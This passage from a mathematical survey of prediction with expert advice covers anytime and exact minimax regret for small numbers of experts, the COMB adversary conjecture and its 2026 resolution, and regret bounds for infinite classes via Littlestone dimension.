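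With $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$, each term is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{T\ln N}$, since $\sum_{t\le T}1/\sqrt t\le2\sqrt T$. The regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ at every time $T$, or 263 in the example. Not knowing the horizon now increases the bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* that no rate of the form $c/\sqrt t$ gives exponential weights a smaller anytime bound. Removing the factor $\sqrt2$ requires another algorithm.

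### The exact anytime regret for two experts

With two experts, the adversary gains an advantage from choosing when the game ends. Suppose the experts always disagree and a fair coin decides each outcome. If their mistake counts differ by $g$ after $t$ rounds, the better expert has made $(t-g)/2$ mistakes. Any learner's expected loss is $t/2$, so its expected regret is half the expected gap $g$. The gap behaves like the distance from the origin of a random walk $X_t$ that moves one step left or right in each round.

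If the game must end at a known $T$, the average distance is about $\sqrt{2T/\pi}$, and the regret is $\sqrt{T/2\pi}\approx0.399\sqrt T$. This is Cover's optimum for two experts. If the adversary may choose the end, it can watch the walk and stop at a moment $\tau$ when the gap is large for the time elapsed. Suppose a learner keeps its regret below $c\sqrt t$ at every $t$. Then

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X_\tau|\le c\;\mathbb E\sqrt\tau$$

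for every such stopping rule. By a theorem of the probabilist Burgess Davis, the ratio $\mathbb E|X_\tau|/\mathbb E\sqrt\tau$ can come as close as we like to a constant $\gamma\approx1.3069$ but cannot exceed it. So $c$ must be at least $\gamma/2\approx0.653$.

Harvey and colleagues found a learner that achieves exactly this constant at every time $t$, and hence the first exact solution of an anytime game. Earlier bounds had put the optimum between $0.564\sqrt t$, a lower bound by Luo and Schapire, and the $0.833\sqrt t$ of exponential weights with a falling rate. The constant $\gamma$ is the positive root of

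$$e^{x^2/2}=\sqrt{\tfrac\pi2}\;x\;\mathrm{erfi}\!\left(\tfrac{x}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \mathrm{erfi}(x)=\frac2{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^xe^{z^2}dz .$$

Harvey and colleagues derived the learner by first solving a version of the game in continuous time, with Brownian motion in place of the random walk. The solution is a function of the time and the gap, and its slope in the gap is the probability of following the expert who is behind. In the real game they replace the slope by the difference between the function's values at gaps $g+1$ and $g-1$, divided by 2. For large $t$ this probability is close to

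$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{erfi}\bigl(g/\sqrt{2t}\bigr)}{\mathrm{erfi}\bigl(\gamma/\sqrt2\bigr)}\right)$$

as long as $g\le\gamma\sqrt t$, and 0 beyond that. The table compares it with exponential weights after 10,000 rounds.

| Gap in mistakes | Optimal learner follows the worse expert | Exponential weights with falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 35% | 30% |
| 100 | 17% | 16% |
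| 131 | 0% | 10% |

The optimal learner shifts probability away from an expert that is slightly behind more slowly than exponential weights does. Once the gap passes $\gamma\sqrt t$, it puts no probability on that expert, whereas exponential weights always leaves some.

Harvey and colleagues show that for any learner, an adversary can bring the regret back to nearly $0.653\sqrt t$ arbitrarily late in the game, so ignoring early regret doesn't help the learner. They also point out that a learner can guarantee a constant times $\sqrt t$ only if the ending time doesn't depend on its own random draws. Otherwise, an adversary who sees past draws can stop the game when the learner has been unusually unlucky, which forces a regret of order $\sqrt{t\log\log t}$. With a fixed horizon, seeing past draws gives the adversary no extra power.

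### Many experts and no horizon

For two experts, not knowing $T$ raises the optimal regret by 64%, from $0.399\sqrt T$ to $0.653\sqrt T$. Harvey and colleagues conjectured that this increase disappears as the number of experts grows, so that the optimal anytime regret approaches $\sqrt{t\ln N/2}$, as in the game with a known horizon. Two years later, *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) reported that the best known anytime guarantee was still the one for exponential weights, a factor of $\sqrt2$ above the lower bound.

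Cai, Gupta and colleagues closed the gap in 2026 in *Prediction with expert advice: Anytime regret with many experts matches the fixed-time constant*. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, give the bound as

$$R_t\le\left(1+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log\log N}{\log N}}\right)\right)\sqrt{\frac{t\ln N}2}\qquad\text{for every }t .$$

An adversary can force regret of $\sqrt{t\ln N/2}$ for large $N$ even when the learner knows the horizon, so no better constant is possible and the conjecture is true.

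But the correction term shrinks very slowly. If the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1, this guarantee would improve on the $\sqrt{t\ln N}$ of exponential weights only with more than about 11 million experts. With 1,000 experts, the result does not by itself show that a learner without a horizon can guarantee regret below 263 in the example.

A horizon can also be unknown but random. Suppose the game ends after each round with the same small probability, so that it lasts $\bar T$ rounds on average. Calder and Drenska show that for many experts the optimal expected regret is then about

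$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi\,\bar T\ln N}{8}},$$

which is 11% below the value for a game of exactly $\bar T$ rounds. The reason is that regret grows like the square root of the length, and the average of $\sqrt T$ over random lengths is smaller than $\sqrt{\bar T}$. The algorithm of Cai, Gupta and colleagues attains this value too, up to a factor that tends to 1 as $N$ grows, without knowing the stopping probability.

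## Exact minimax regret for a small number of experts

When the number of experts $N$ is fixed and the game is long, the minimax regret is a constant times $\sqrt T$. Exponential weights achieves the constant $\sqrt{\ln N/2}$, which is optimal only in the limit of many experts. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, an adversary can push the regret of exponential weights to nearly 59, while the optimal learner keeps it to 40. Finding the optimal learner requires solving the game exactly. Cover did this for two experts in 1965. The solution for five experts dates from September 2026, and nobody has one for six.

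### Why the adversary treats all experts alike

The exact results are for the version of the game with gains, in which the learner must pick an expert to follow in each round. This version can be slightly harder for the learner than predicting bits. With three experts and one round, its value is 2/3 instead of 1/2, because the adversary can choose one expert at random to be right. In long games the difference disappears, and the constants below hold for both versions.

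*Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, by Nick Gravin, Yuval Peres and Balasubramanian Sivan, shows that the adversary can give every expert the same chance of being right in each round without reducing the regret. If one expert had a better chance than the others, the learner's best reply would be to follow that expert. Raising the others to the same chance would not increase the learner's gain, and it could not lower the best expert's total.

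Against such a balanced adversary all learners do equally well, since every choice has the same expected gain. The learner's expected total is therefore the average of the experts' totals $G_1,\dots,G_N$, and the regret is

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_i G_i-\frac1N\sum_iG_i\Bigr].$$

This difference stays the same on average while one expert leads alone, because the leader gains at the same expected rate as everyone else. It grows only in rounds that begin with a tie for first place, when the maximum rises if any of the tied experts is right. So the adversary tries to make the two leading experts tie as often as possible.

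### Two experts

With two experts, the adversary tosses a fair coin in each round, as in the anytime game. Each round that begins with a tie adds 1/2 to the expected regret. For even $T$, the expected total is exactly

$$\frac T2\binom{T}{T/2}2^{-T}\approx\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\pi}},$$

which is 39.9 for $T=10{,}000$.

The learner can hold the regret to this number against every adversary. Suppose the gap between the experts is $d$ and $\ell$ rounds remain, including the current one. Let $S_n$ be the position of a random walk after $n$ steps of $\pm1$. If the adversary keeps tossing coins, the expected regret still to come is

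$$f(d,\ell)=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb E|d+S_\ell|-d\bigr).$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the learner follows the expert who is behind. If the leader is right, the learner loses $q$ on the leader and the gap grows to $d+1$. If the other expert is right, the learner wins $q$ back and the gap shrinks to $d-1$. The optimal $q$ makes the two cases equally bad:

$$q+f(d+1,\ell-1)=-q+f(d-1,\ell-1).$$

Solving for $q$ gives

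$$q=\Pr(S_{\ell-1}>d)+\tfrac12\Pr(S_{\ell-1}=d).$$

This is the probability that coin tosses in later rounds would put the trailing expert ahead, with a tie counted as half. A round in which both experts are right or both are wrong uses up time without helping the adversary.

The next table shows how often the learner should follow an expert who is 50 points behind in a game of 10,000 rounds.

| Rounds left | Optimal learner | Exponential weights |
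|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 30% | 24% |
| 5,000 | 24% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 24% |

With a fixed learning rate, the weights in exponential weights depend only on the gap between the experts' cumulative losses. The trailing expert therefore gets too little weight early in the game and too much near the end, when it has too little time left to catch up.

### A game that ends at random

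The time left drops out of the problem if the game ends with the same probability $\delta$ before each round, so that it lasts about $1/\delta$ rounds on average. The future regret $f(d)$ then depends only on the gap:

$$f(d)=\frac{1-\delta}{2}\bigl(f(d-1)+f(d+1)\bigr)\quad(d\ge1),\qquad f(0)=(1-\delta)\bigl(f(1)+\tfrac12\bigr).$$

The solutions of the first equation are combinations of two exponentials in $d$, one growing and one shrinking. Regret cannot grow exponentially with the gap, so $f(d)=f(0)\,\xi^d$ with

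$$\xi=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-(1-\delta)^2}}{1-\delta}\approx1-\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

The second equation then gives

$$f(0)=\frac{1-\delta}{2\sqrt{1-(1-\delta)^2}}\approx\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\delta}} .$$

For $\delta=1/10{,}000$ this is 35.4, compared with 39.9 for a game of exactly 10,000 rounds.

The number $\xi$ is also the probability that a gap of one closes before the game ends, and a gap of $d$ closes with probability $\xi^d$. Once the experts are level, each has an even chance of finishing first. The optimal learner follows the trailing expert with probability $\tfrac12\xi^d$, which is again the probability that this expert finishes first. When the expert is 50 points behind, this probability is 25%.

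Exponential weights follows the trailing expert with probability $1/(1+e^{\eta d})$. Unless $\xi=1$, no learning rate $\eta$ makes this equal to $\tfrac12\xi^d$ at both $d=1$ and $d=2$. The optimal learner for two experts is unique, so exponential weights is not optimal at any learning rate. Gravin, Peres and Sivan prove that no weighted average of exponential weights algorithms with different learning rates is optimal either.

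They also point out that the learner would gain nothing from knowing in advance when the game will end, because the optimal adversary is balanced and forces the same regret either way. The adversary, however, might benefit from knowing.

### Three experts and COMB

For three experts, Gravin, Peres and Sivan found the exact solution for every $\delta$. They guessed how the adversary would split the experts, solved the resulting recurrence, and chose the learner's probabilities so that the adversary had no reason to prefer one of its splits to another. They then checked that none of the eight possible sets of correct experts could do better. The optimal regret is

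$$\frac23\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\sqrt{1-(1-\delta)^2}}\approx\frac{2}{3\sqrt{2\delta}},$$

or 47.1 for $\delta=1/10{,}000$.

Let $d_{ij}$ be the gap between the experts ranked $i$ and $j$. The learner follows the third-ranked expert with probability $\tfrac13\xi^{d_{13}+d_{23}}$, the second with probability $\tfrac12\xi^{d_{12}}-\tfrac16\xi^{d_{13}+d_{23}}$, and the leader otherwise. If the second expert is 50 points behind the leader and the third is 50 points behind the second, the learner follows the leader with probability 73%, the second expert with probability 23%, and the third with probability 4%.

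The adversary's strategy depends almost entirely on how the experts rank by their gains so far. It tosses a fair coin to make either the leader right or the other two. Except in some ties, it does just as well by making either the second-ranked expert right or the other two. This second split is the three-expert case of COMB, an adversary strategy for any number of experts that tosses a fair coin to make either all the odd-ranked experts right or all the even-ranked ones.

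Gravin, Peres and Sivan conjectured that COMB is asymptotically optimal for every $N$, meaning that the ratio of its regret to the minimax value tends to 1 as the game gets longer. Their evidence for four experts came from computer calculations of the exact optimal adversary. Its choices depended on $\delta$ and the sizes of the gaps as well as the ranking, but as $\delta$ shrank, its regret approached the value they had proved for COMB, $\frac{\pi}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\delta}}$.

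If the conjecture were true, it would also suggest a practical learner. The learner simulates COMB from the current scores to the end of the game and follows the expert who is leading at the end. This rule is optimal for two and three experts.

### From the game to a differential equation

The exponential formulas that solve the game for two and three experts do not extend to four. Nadejda Drenska and Robert Kohn instead showed that the game's value approaches the solution of a differential equation as the game gets longer. *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos, 2026) sets out the steps of this method for a game that ends with probability $\delta$ in each round.

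1. Let $x_i$ be expert $i$'s total gain minus the learner's. The regret at the end of the game is $\max_i x_i$. Let $V_\delta(x)$ be the expected final regret if both sides play optimally from the state $x$.

2. In each round, the adversary chooses a set $J$ of experts who are right. Let $\alpha(J)$ be the probability that the learner follows one of them, and let $e_J$ be the vector with 1 for each expert in $J$ and 0 for the others. Then
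$$V_\delta(x)=\delta\max_ix_i+(1-\delta)\min_\alpha\max_J\bigl[V_\delta(x+e_J)-\alpha(J)\bigr].$$

3. The game lasts about $1/\delta$ rounds, and in that time the gaps reach a size of about $1/\sqrt\delta$. So we measure regret in units of $1/\sqrt\delta$ and define $u_\delta(x)=\sqrt\delta\,V_\delta(x/\sqrt\delta)$. One round now moves the state by only $\sqrt\delta$.

4. For such a small step,
$$u(x+\sqrt\delta\,e_J)\approx u(x)+\sqrt\delta\sum_{i\in J}\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}+\frac\delta2D_J^2u ,$$
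where $D_J^2u$ is the second derivative of $u$ in the direction $e_J$, that is, its curvature. The terms of order $\sqrt\delta$ are much larger than those of order $\delta$. The learner cancels them by following each expert $i$ with probability $\partial u/\partial x_i$. These numbers are never negative and add up to 1, because raising every coordinate by the same amount raises $u$ by that amount. Any other choice gives some expert too little probability, and the adversary can make that expert right.

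5. Only terms of order $\delta$ are left. Dividing by $\delta$ and letting $\delta$ tend to 0 gives
$$u-\frac12\max_JD_J^2u=\max_ix_i .$$

Drenska and Kohn proved that $u_\delta$ converges to the solution of this equation. Their proof covers solutions that may lack second derivatives at some points, which satisfy the equation in a weaker sense.

The solution $u$ gives both players' strategies, and its slopes are the learner's probabilities. The adversary picks the set $J$ of experts along which $u$ curves most, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether the experts in $J$ or all the others are right. The curvature is the same along any set and its complement because $u$ is linear in the direction that raises all coordinates equally. Starting from a tie, the regret is about $u(0)/\sqrt\delta$.

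With two experts the equation is easy to solve. Let $g=x_1-x_2\ge0$ and write $u=x_2+h(g)$. Then $h-\tfrac12h''=g$, and the solutions that do not grow exponentially are $h=g+Ae^{-\sqrt2\,g}$. At a tie the learner must follow each expert with probability 1/2, so $h'(0)=1/2$ and $A=1/(2\sqrt2)$. Hence

$$u=x_1+\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\,e^{-\sqrt2(x_1-x_2)} ,$$

and $u(0)/\sqrt\delta$ is the regret $1/(2\sqrt{2\delta})$ from the recurrence. The slope in $x_2$ is $\tfrac12e^{-\sqrt2(x_1-x_2)}$, which is the limit of the learner's rule $\tfrac12\xi^d$.

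For a game of exactly $T$ rounds, the solution $U(\tau,x)$ also depends on the fraction $\tau$ of the game remaining. The equation becomes $\partial U/\partial\tau=\tfrac12\max_JD_J^2U$, with $U=\max_ix_i$ at $\tau=0$, and the regret starting from a tie is about $U(1,0)\sqrt T$.

### Four experts

If we write a split as a pattern of 1s and 0s in rank order, COMB is 1010 for four experts. With two or three experts, separating the leader from the rest is an optimal split everywhere. Along this direction, the leader can move away from the others forever, which rules out the growing exponential in the solution. Symmetry at ties determines the remaining constants.

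The optimal splits for four experts are 1010 and 1001. Moving in either direction along either split soon leads to a tie between two neighbouring experts. The solution on each line therefore depends on its values at two different ties, which are also unknown.

Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2020), in *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy*, solved this problem by first assuming that the adversary plays COMB. In the limit, the gaps between the ranked experts then behave like a Brownian motion that is reflected whenever a gap closes, and the regret depends on how long the two leaders are tied. They used this to derive and solve equations for the values of $u$ at ties, then checked that no other split has a larger curvature at any state. COMB is therefore asymptotically optimal for four experts, with $u(0)=\pi/(4\sqrt2)$, as Gravin, Peres and Sivan had conjectured.

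### Five experts

The first evidence against COMB came from Chase (2019), *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy*, who computed exact regrets for five experts in games of up to 350 rounds. He compared COMB, which is 10101, with 10100, the split that puts the first- and third-ranked experts against the other three. 10100 is already strictly better in a game of five rounds. If two strategies have regrets $c\sqrt T$ and $c'\sqrt T$, the difference of their squared regrets, divided by $T$, tends to $c^2-c'^2$. In Chase's computation this quantity stayed almost constant and above zero.

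*Numerical solution of a PDE arising from prediction with expert advice* (2026), by Jeff Calder, Drenska and Drisana Mosaphir, solved the differential equation numerically for up to ten experts. The results suggested that the pattern 10100 is optimal at every state for five experts, and that no fixed pattern is optimal at every state for six or more.

In September 2026 came the proof for five experts. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, derived a formula for $u$ and proved that 10100 has the largest curvature at every state. The limiting regret from a tie is

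$$u(0)=\frac{45\pi^2}{512\sqrt2}\approx0.613 .$$

They solved the equation along the direction 10100, where it becomes $F''=F$ for the scaled excess $F$ of $u$ over $x_1$. As with four experts, both ends of each line lie at ties. At each tie the learner must follow the two tied experts equally often, and this condition links the unknown values at different ties. For a suitable subset of states, these conditions reduce to an ordinary differential equation for a single function. The $\pi^2$ comes from the integral $\int_0^\infty s/\sinh s\,ds=\pi^2/4$, which appears in that function's value at the origin.

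The formula has three parts because the lines end at different ties depending on the gaps. The first two parts are the four-expert solution plus one integral that accounts for the fifth expert.

The formula also gives the learner's probabilities. When the experts are nearly level, expert $i$'s probability is about $\tfrac15+\tfrac53u(0)(x_i-\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average of the five coordinates. With $\delta=1/10{,}000$, a leader five points ahead of four tied experts has probability 24%, and the other four have 19% each.

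Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos found the same solution independently, starting from reflected Brownian motion as in the four-expert case. For five experts there are sixteen essentially different splits, so the three regions give 48 inequalities to check. Bayraktar and colleagues proved these by hand and used Mathematica only to check long calculations. Calder and Drenska reduced their inequalities to 21 in one variable, which a computer proved with exact fractions. They also checked the argument with the proof assistant Lean, except for the step that identifies their formula as the equation's unique solution in the weaker sense. For that step they cite a theorem from the four-expert paper. They say that ChatGPT and Claude helped develop the proof and prepare the paper.

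### The constants

Calder and Drenska (2026), in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*, transferred the solution to games of exactly $T$ rounds. The pattern 10100 is again optimal at every state. The proof depends on the signs of 41 functions of one variable, which a computer established with interval arithmetic. Lean has checked the two main theorems, and Calder and Drenska report the same use of ChatGPT and Claude.

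The regret constant for $T$ rounds is $2/\sqrt\pi\approx1.128$ times the constant for random stopping, the same ratio as in the limit of many experts. This ratio holds whenever one pattern is optimal at every state in both games, because the adversary then plays the same way however long the game is.

| Experts | Regret with stopping probability $\delta$ | Regret with $T$ rounds | $T=10{,}000$ | Exponential weights | Random halves |
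|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\frac{\sqrt2}{4}\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\approx\frac{0.354}{\sqrt\delta}$ | $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt T\approx0.399\sqrt T$ | 40 | 59 | 40 |
| 3 | $\frac{\sqrt2}{3}\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\approx\frac{0.471}{\sqrt\delta}$ | $\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\sqrt\pi}\sqrt T\approx0.532\sqrt T$ | 53 | 74 | 49 |
| 4 | $\frac{\pi}{4\sqrt2}\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\approx\frac{0.555}{\sqrt\delta}$ | $\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\sqrt T\approx0.627\sqrt T$ | 63 | 83 | 59 |
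| 5 | $\frac{45\pi^2}{512\sqrt2}\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\approx\frac{0.613}{\sqrt\delta}$ | $\frac{45\pi^{3/2}}{256\sqrt2}\sqrt T\approx0.692\sqrt T$ | 69 | 90 | 64 |

The last column gives the regret against the random-halves adversary from the previous section, which ignores the ranking. With five experts, an adversary that uses the ranking raises the regret from 64 to 69. The worst-case regret of exponential weights is 48% above the optimum for two experts and 30% above it for five.

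### Six or more experts

Chase's computations had already suggested that six experts would be different. In a game of 13 rounds, an adversary that switches between the patterns 101001 and 100101 does slightly better than one that uses any single pattern throughout. Chase gives the values as 9.1445 and 9.1433. These must include the 6.5 that every learner gains on average against such splits, so the regrets are 2.6445 and 2.6433.

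In October 2026, Calder and Drenska proved in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* that for $N\ge6$ experts, no fixed rank pattern is optimal at every state, whether the game ends at a random time or after $T$ rounds.

- If the lowest-ranked experts are very far behind, they no longer matter, and the rest of the game is one with fewer experts. The first five digits of an optimal pattern must therefore be optimal for five experts. The paper shows that 10100 is the only such pattern, apart from its complement 01011, which describes the same split.
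- If one expert is far ahead of all the others, an optimal pattern can group at most one other expert with the leader. Since 10100 already does so, all further digits must be 0. This leaves only 101000 for six experts, and the same pattern with more zeros for larger pools.
- The last candidate fails when three experts are level in front and all the others are level behind them. If it were optimal everywhere, $u$ would have to curve more along these states than the equation allows.

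Choosing a pattern at random in each round, with fixed probabilities, does not help the adversary either. Its optimal strategy must depend on the size of the gaps, and that strategy is unknown. Lean has checked the main results, assuming some known properties of the value functions, and the authors again acknowledge help from ChatGPT and Claude.

Although $u$ has no known formula for six or more experts, the paper determines the learner's optimal behaviour when one expert is far ahead. For example, with six experts, $\delta=1/10{,}000$ and a leader 200 points ahead of five tied experts, the learner should follow one of the five with a total probability of about 6%, compared with 3% if there were only one trailing expert. The paper also improves the upper bounds on the regret from a tie. For six experts, that regret lies between $0.615/\sqrt\delta$ and $0.706/\sqrt\delta$.

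### Does COMB fail from a tied start?

The conjecture of Gravin, Peres and Sivan concerns the regret that COMB forces when all experts start level, while the 2026 theorems concern which split has the largest curvature at each state of the limiting equation. For five experts, COMB has the largest curvature only where $x_1=x_2$ and $x_3=x_4$. At every other state, the split 10100 has strictly larger curvature.

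The tied start is one of the states where COMB is optimal. When all five experts are level, the curvature of a split into groups of $j$ and $5-j$ is proportional to $j(5-j)$, so every split into two and three is optimal, including COMB and 10100. If the game stayed close to the states where COMB is optimal, playing COMB would lower the adversary's final regret by almost nothing. Calder and Drenska therefore say that their theorem does not by itself refute the conjecture.

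The game probably does not stay there. Under COMB, the first- and second-ranked experts are never right in the same round. Once they are clearly apart from each other and from the third, the gap between them grows or shrinks by one with equal probability, as in the game with two experts. The gap should therefore reach a size of order $\sqrt T$, and COMB would then be strictly worse than 10100 in most rounds. Chase's computations, which start from a tie, agree with this but stop at 350 rounds.

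Calder and Drenska have announced a proof that COMB is not asymptotically optimal in the discrete game with five or more experts. They list the paper, *No fixed rank strategy is asymptotically optimal for six or more experts*, as in preparation, and it had not appeared by early December 2026. Vladimir Kobzar, Kohn and Zhilei Wang proved in 2020 that, for any number of experts, COMB forces at least as much regret as a fully randomised adversary in long games of $T$ rounds. With five experts, COMB forces regret of at least $0.58\sqrt T$, while the optimum is $0.69\sqrt T$.

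## Regret against an infinite hypothesis class

For a large pool of $N$ experts, the optimal regret is about $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. This formula gives infinity for an infinite hypothesis class $H$. Unequal starting weights help only if $H$ is countable, and even then they give no single regret bound for all of $H$.

The Standard Optimal Algorithm can handle infinite classes because its mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension $d$. But like halving, it deletes every hypothesis that disagrees with an outcome, so it needs one that is always right.

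If the Littlestone dimension $d$ is infinite, an adversary can force any learner's regret to grow linearly in $T$. The adversary walks down a mistake tree of depth $T$, choosing each label by a fair coin toss. The learner makes $T/2$ mistakes on average, while some hypothesis fits all the labels, so the expected regret is $T/2$. Thresholds on $[0,1]$ have infinite $d$. When $d$ is finite, a learner can keep its regret to order $\sqrt{dT}$, even if the class is infinite and every hypothesis errs.

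### A finite pool that copies the class

In *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009), Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz replaced the class $H$ with a finite pool of experts, one for every set $I$ of at most $d$ of the $T$ rounds. Expert $I$ starts with $V=H$ and does the following in round $t$.

1. It works out what the Standard Optimal Algorithm would predict at $x_t$ with the version space $V$.
2. If $t$ is not in $I$, it makes that prediction. If $t$ is in $I$, it predicts the opposite.
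3. It keeps the hypotheses in $V$ that agree with its own prediction.

The expert's predictions do not depend on the outcomes. The set $I$ is a guess at the rounds in which the Standard Optimal Algorithm would make a mistake if the labels came from some hypothesis.

For every hypothesis $h$ and every sequence of points $x_1,\dots,x_T$, one of these experts predicts exactly as $h$ does. To find it, run the Standard Optimal Algorithm on the points with the labels $h(x_1),\dots,h(x_T)$. Since $h$ fits these labels, the algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes. Let $I$ be the set of rounds in which it makes them. Expert $I$ and the algorithm start with the same version space. As long as their version spaces agree, expert $I$ reverses the algorithm's prediction exactly when that prediction differs from $h(x_t)$, so the expert predicts $h(x_t)$. Both then keep the hypotheses that agree with this label,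 so their version spaces still agree in the next round. By induction, expert $I$ predicts as $h$ does in every round.

This applies to the best hypothesis too, so the best expert in the pool makes no more mistakes than the best hypothesis in the class. The learner can run exponential weights over the pool, and its regret against the class is at most $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, where

$$N=\sum_{L=0}^{d}\binom TL\le\left(\frac{eT}{d}\right)^d\qquad\text{for }T\ge d\ge1.$$

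For the single-point functions on the natural numbers, where $d=1$, the pool has $T+1$ experts. The Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts 0 at every new point, so the expert with $I=\emptyset$ always predicts 0. The expert with $I=\{i\}$ predicts 0 until round $i$, predicts 1 at $x_i$, and follows $h_{x_i}$ from then on. If $x_i$ had come up before round $i$, this expert has predicted both 0 and 1 at the same point, so its version space is empty. It then predicts 0 for the rest of the game instead, and its only effect is to take up some weight. For $T=10{,}000$ the regret bound is 215, against 263 for a pool of only a million arbitrary experts.

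With $d=3$ and $T=10{,}000$, there are about $1.7\times10^{11}$ experts. The logarithm of this number is only 25.8, so the regret is at most 359, or 3.6% of the rounds. There are far too many experts to run, and each would also have to compute Littlestone dimensions. Ben-David and colleagues studied which guarantees exist and set aside how much computation they require.

The experts must compute their predictions during play because the adversary chooses the points one at a time. If the learner knew all the points in advance, it could create one expert for each pattern of labels that the class produces on them. The Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma limits the number of patterns to $\sum_{L\le v}\binom TL$, where $v$ is the VC dimension. Thresholds would then be easy, since they produce only $T+1$ patterns. The pool of Ben-David and colleagues gives a version of this lemma for points chosen during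 play, with $d$ in place of $v$.

The construction also applies to linear separators, which predict according to the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$ for a weight vector $w$. This class has infinite Littlestone dimension when $x$ has two or more coordinates. The remedy is to count a separator as wrong whenever $|\langle w,x\rangle|$ is below some margin $\mu$, even if the sign is right. If $w$ and $x$ have length at most 1, the corresponding dimension is at most $1/\mu^2$ in any number of coordinates, by the Perceptron mistake bound. With $\mu=0.1$ and a million rounds, the learner makes at most about 26,300 more mistakes than the best separator does under this stricter count.

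### Removing the logarithm

Ben-David and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every class, using a mistake tree of depth $d$. The adversary divides the game into $d$ blocks of $T/d$ rounds. It presents the same point throughout a block and tosses a fair coin for each label, then moves to the child for the more frequent label. Some hypothesis agrees with the majority label in every block, while the learner loses 1/2 per round on average.

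Each block is a game with two experts who always disagree. In $m$ rounds of coin tosses the majority label beats $m/2$ by at least $\sqrt{m/8}$ on average, and by about $\sqrt{m/2\pi}$ when $m$ is large. Adding up the $d$ blocks gives a regret of at least

$$d\sqrt{\frac{T}{8d}}=\sqrt{\frac{dT}{8}} .$$

For $d=3$ and $T=10{,}000$, the lower bound is 61, and the more exact average gives 69. The upper bound, 359, is about five times as large, and the ratio grows like $\sqrt{\ln(T/d)}$. Ben-David and colleagues left closing this gap as their main open problem.

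Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) closed the gap in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* by proving that the optimal regret is at most $C\sqrt{dT}$, where the constant $C$ is the same for all classes. The older bound has a logarithm because two experts count separately in the pool even if they differ in only one round out of 10,000 and so have almost equal losses.

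The proof uses a coin-tossing game. The adversary presents $T$ points one by one, and after each point a fair coin colours it red or blue. A hypothesis's imbalance is the difference between the numbers of red and blue points that it labels 1. The expected largest imbalance in the class, when the adversary picks the points to maximize it, is the sequential Rademacher complexity. Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari had shown that the optimal regret is at most twice this number. The imbalance is of order $\sqrt T$ for one fixed expert, but the largest imbalance among $N$ experts can be of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, so the bound can again include a factor of $\sqrt{\ln N}$.

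A technique called chaining avoids this by approximating each hypothesis in stages. Say that an expert is within $\varepsilon$ of $h$ if the two disagree in at most $\varepsilon T$ rounds, and take $\varepsilon=1,\tfrac14,\tfrac1{16}$ and so on. The imbalance of $h$ is that of a crude approximation plus a series of corrections. A correction at scale $\varepsilon$ involves only about $\varepsilon T$ rounds, so its typical size is $\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$. If $(C/\varepsilon)^d$ experts were enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of every hypothesis, the largest correction at that scale would be of order

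$$\sqrt{\varepsilon T\cdot d\ln(C/\varepsilon)} .$$

The contribution from scale $\varepsilon$ falls by nearly a factor of 2 each time $\varepsilon$ falls by a factor of 4. The sum over all scales is therefore of order $\sqrt{dT}$, which removes the logarithm of $T$ from the bound.

When the points are known in advance, such small pools exist, with the VC dimension in the exponent. Alon and colleagues left open whether the same holds for points chosen during play. They proved a weaker statement that is enough for the argument: there is a probability distribution over experts such that, for every $h$, a random expert drawn from it is within $\varepsilon$ of $h$ with probability at least $(\varepsilon/C)^d$. The coin tosses give an unusually large imbalance to only a small share of the experts. If that share is below $(\varepsilon/C)^d$, at least one expert close to $h$ has a normal imbalance.

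To draw an expert from this distribution, pick $d/\varepsilon$ of the $T$ rounds at random. Then choose a set $I$ of at most $d$ of these, and let the expert update its version space only in the sampled rounds. Suppose $I$ is the right set for $h$. While the expert still disagrees with $h$ in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rounds, about one in every $1/\varepsilon$ sampled rounds has a disagreement, and each disagreement lowers the dimension of the version space. A sample of $d/\varepsilon$ rounds therefore leaves few disagreements. For $d=3$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the sample has 300 rounds and there are 4.5 million possible sets, regardless of $T$.

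Together with the lower bound, this makes the optimal regret $\Theta(\sqrt{dT})$ for $T\ge d$. Filmus and colleagues write it as $\Theta(\sqrt{dT}+d)$, which is equivalent when $T\ge d$. Since Alon and colleagues do not work out $C$, their theorem does not by itself lower the figure of 359 in the example. Their proof also bounds the optimal regret without describing a learner that attains it.

### When the best hypothesis makes k mistakes

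The bound $\sqrt{dT}$ does not depend on how good the best hypothesis is. If the best hypothesis makes at most $k$ mistakes, exponential weights over Ben-David and colleagues' pool of $N$ experts has regret at most $\sqrt{2k\ln N}+\ln N$. For $d=3$, $k=100$ and $T=10{,}000$, this bound is 98. It rises to 129 for a million rounds, even though the best hypothesis still makes at most 100 mistakes. With $k=0$ and $T=10{,}000$, the bound is 25.8, whereas the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most 3 mistakes.

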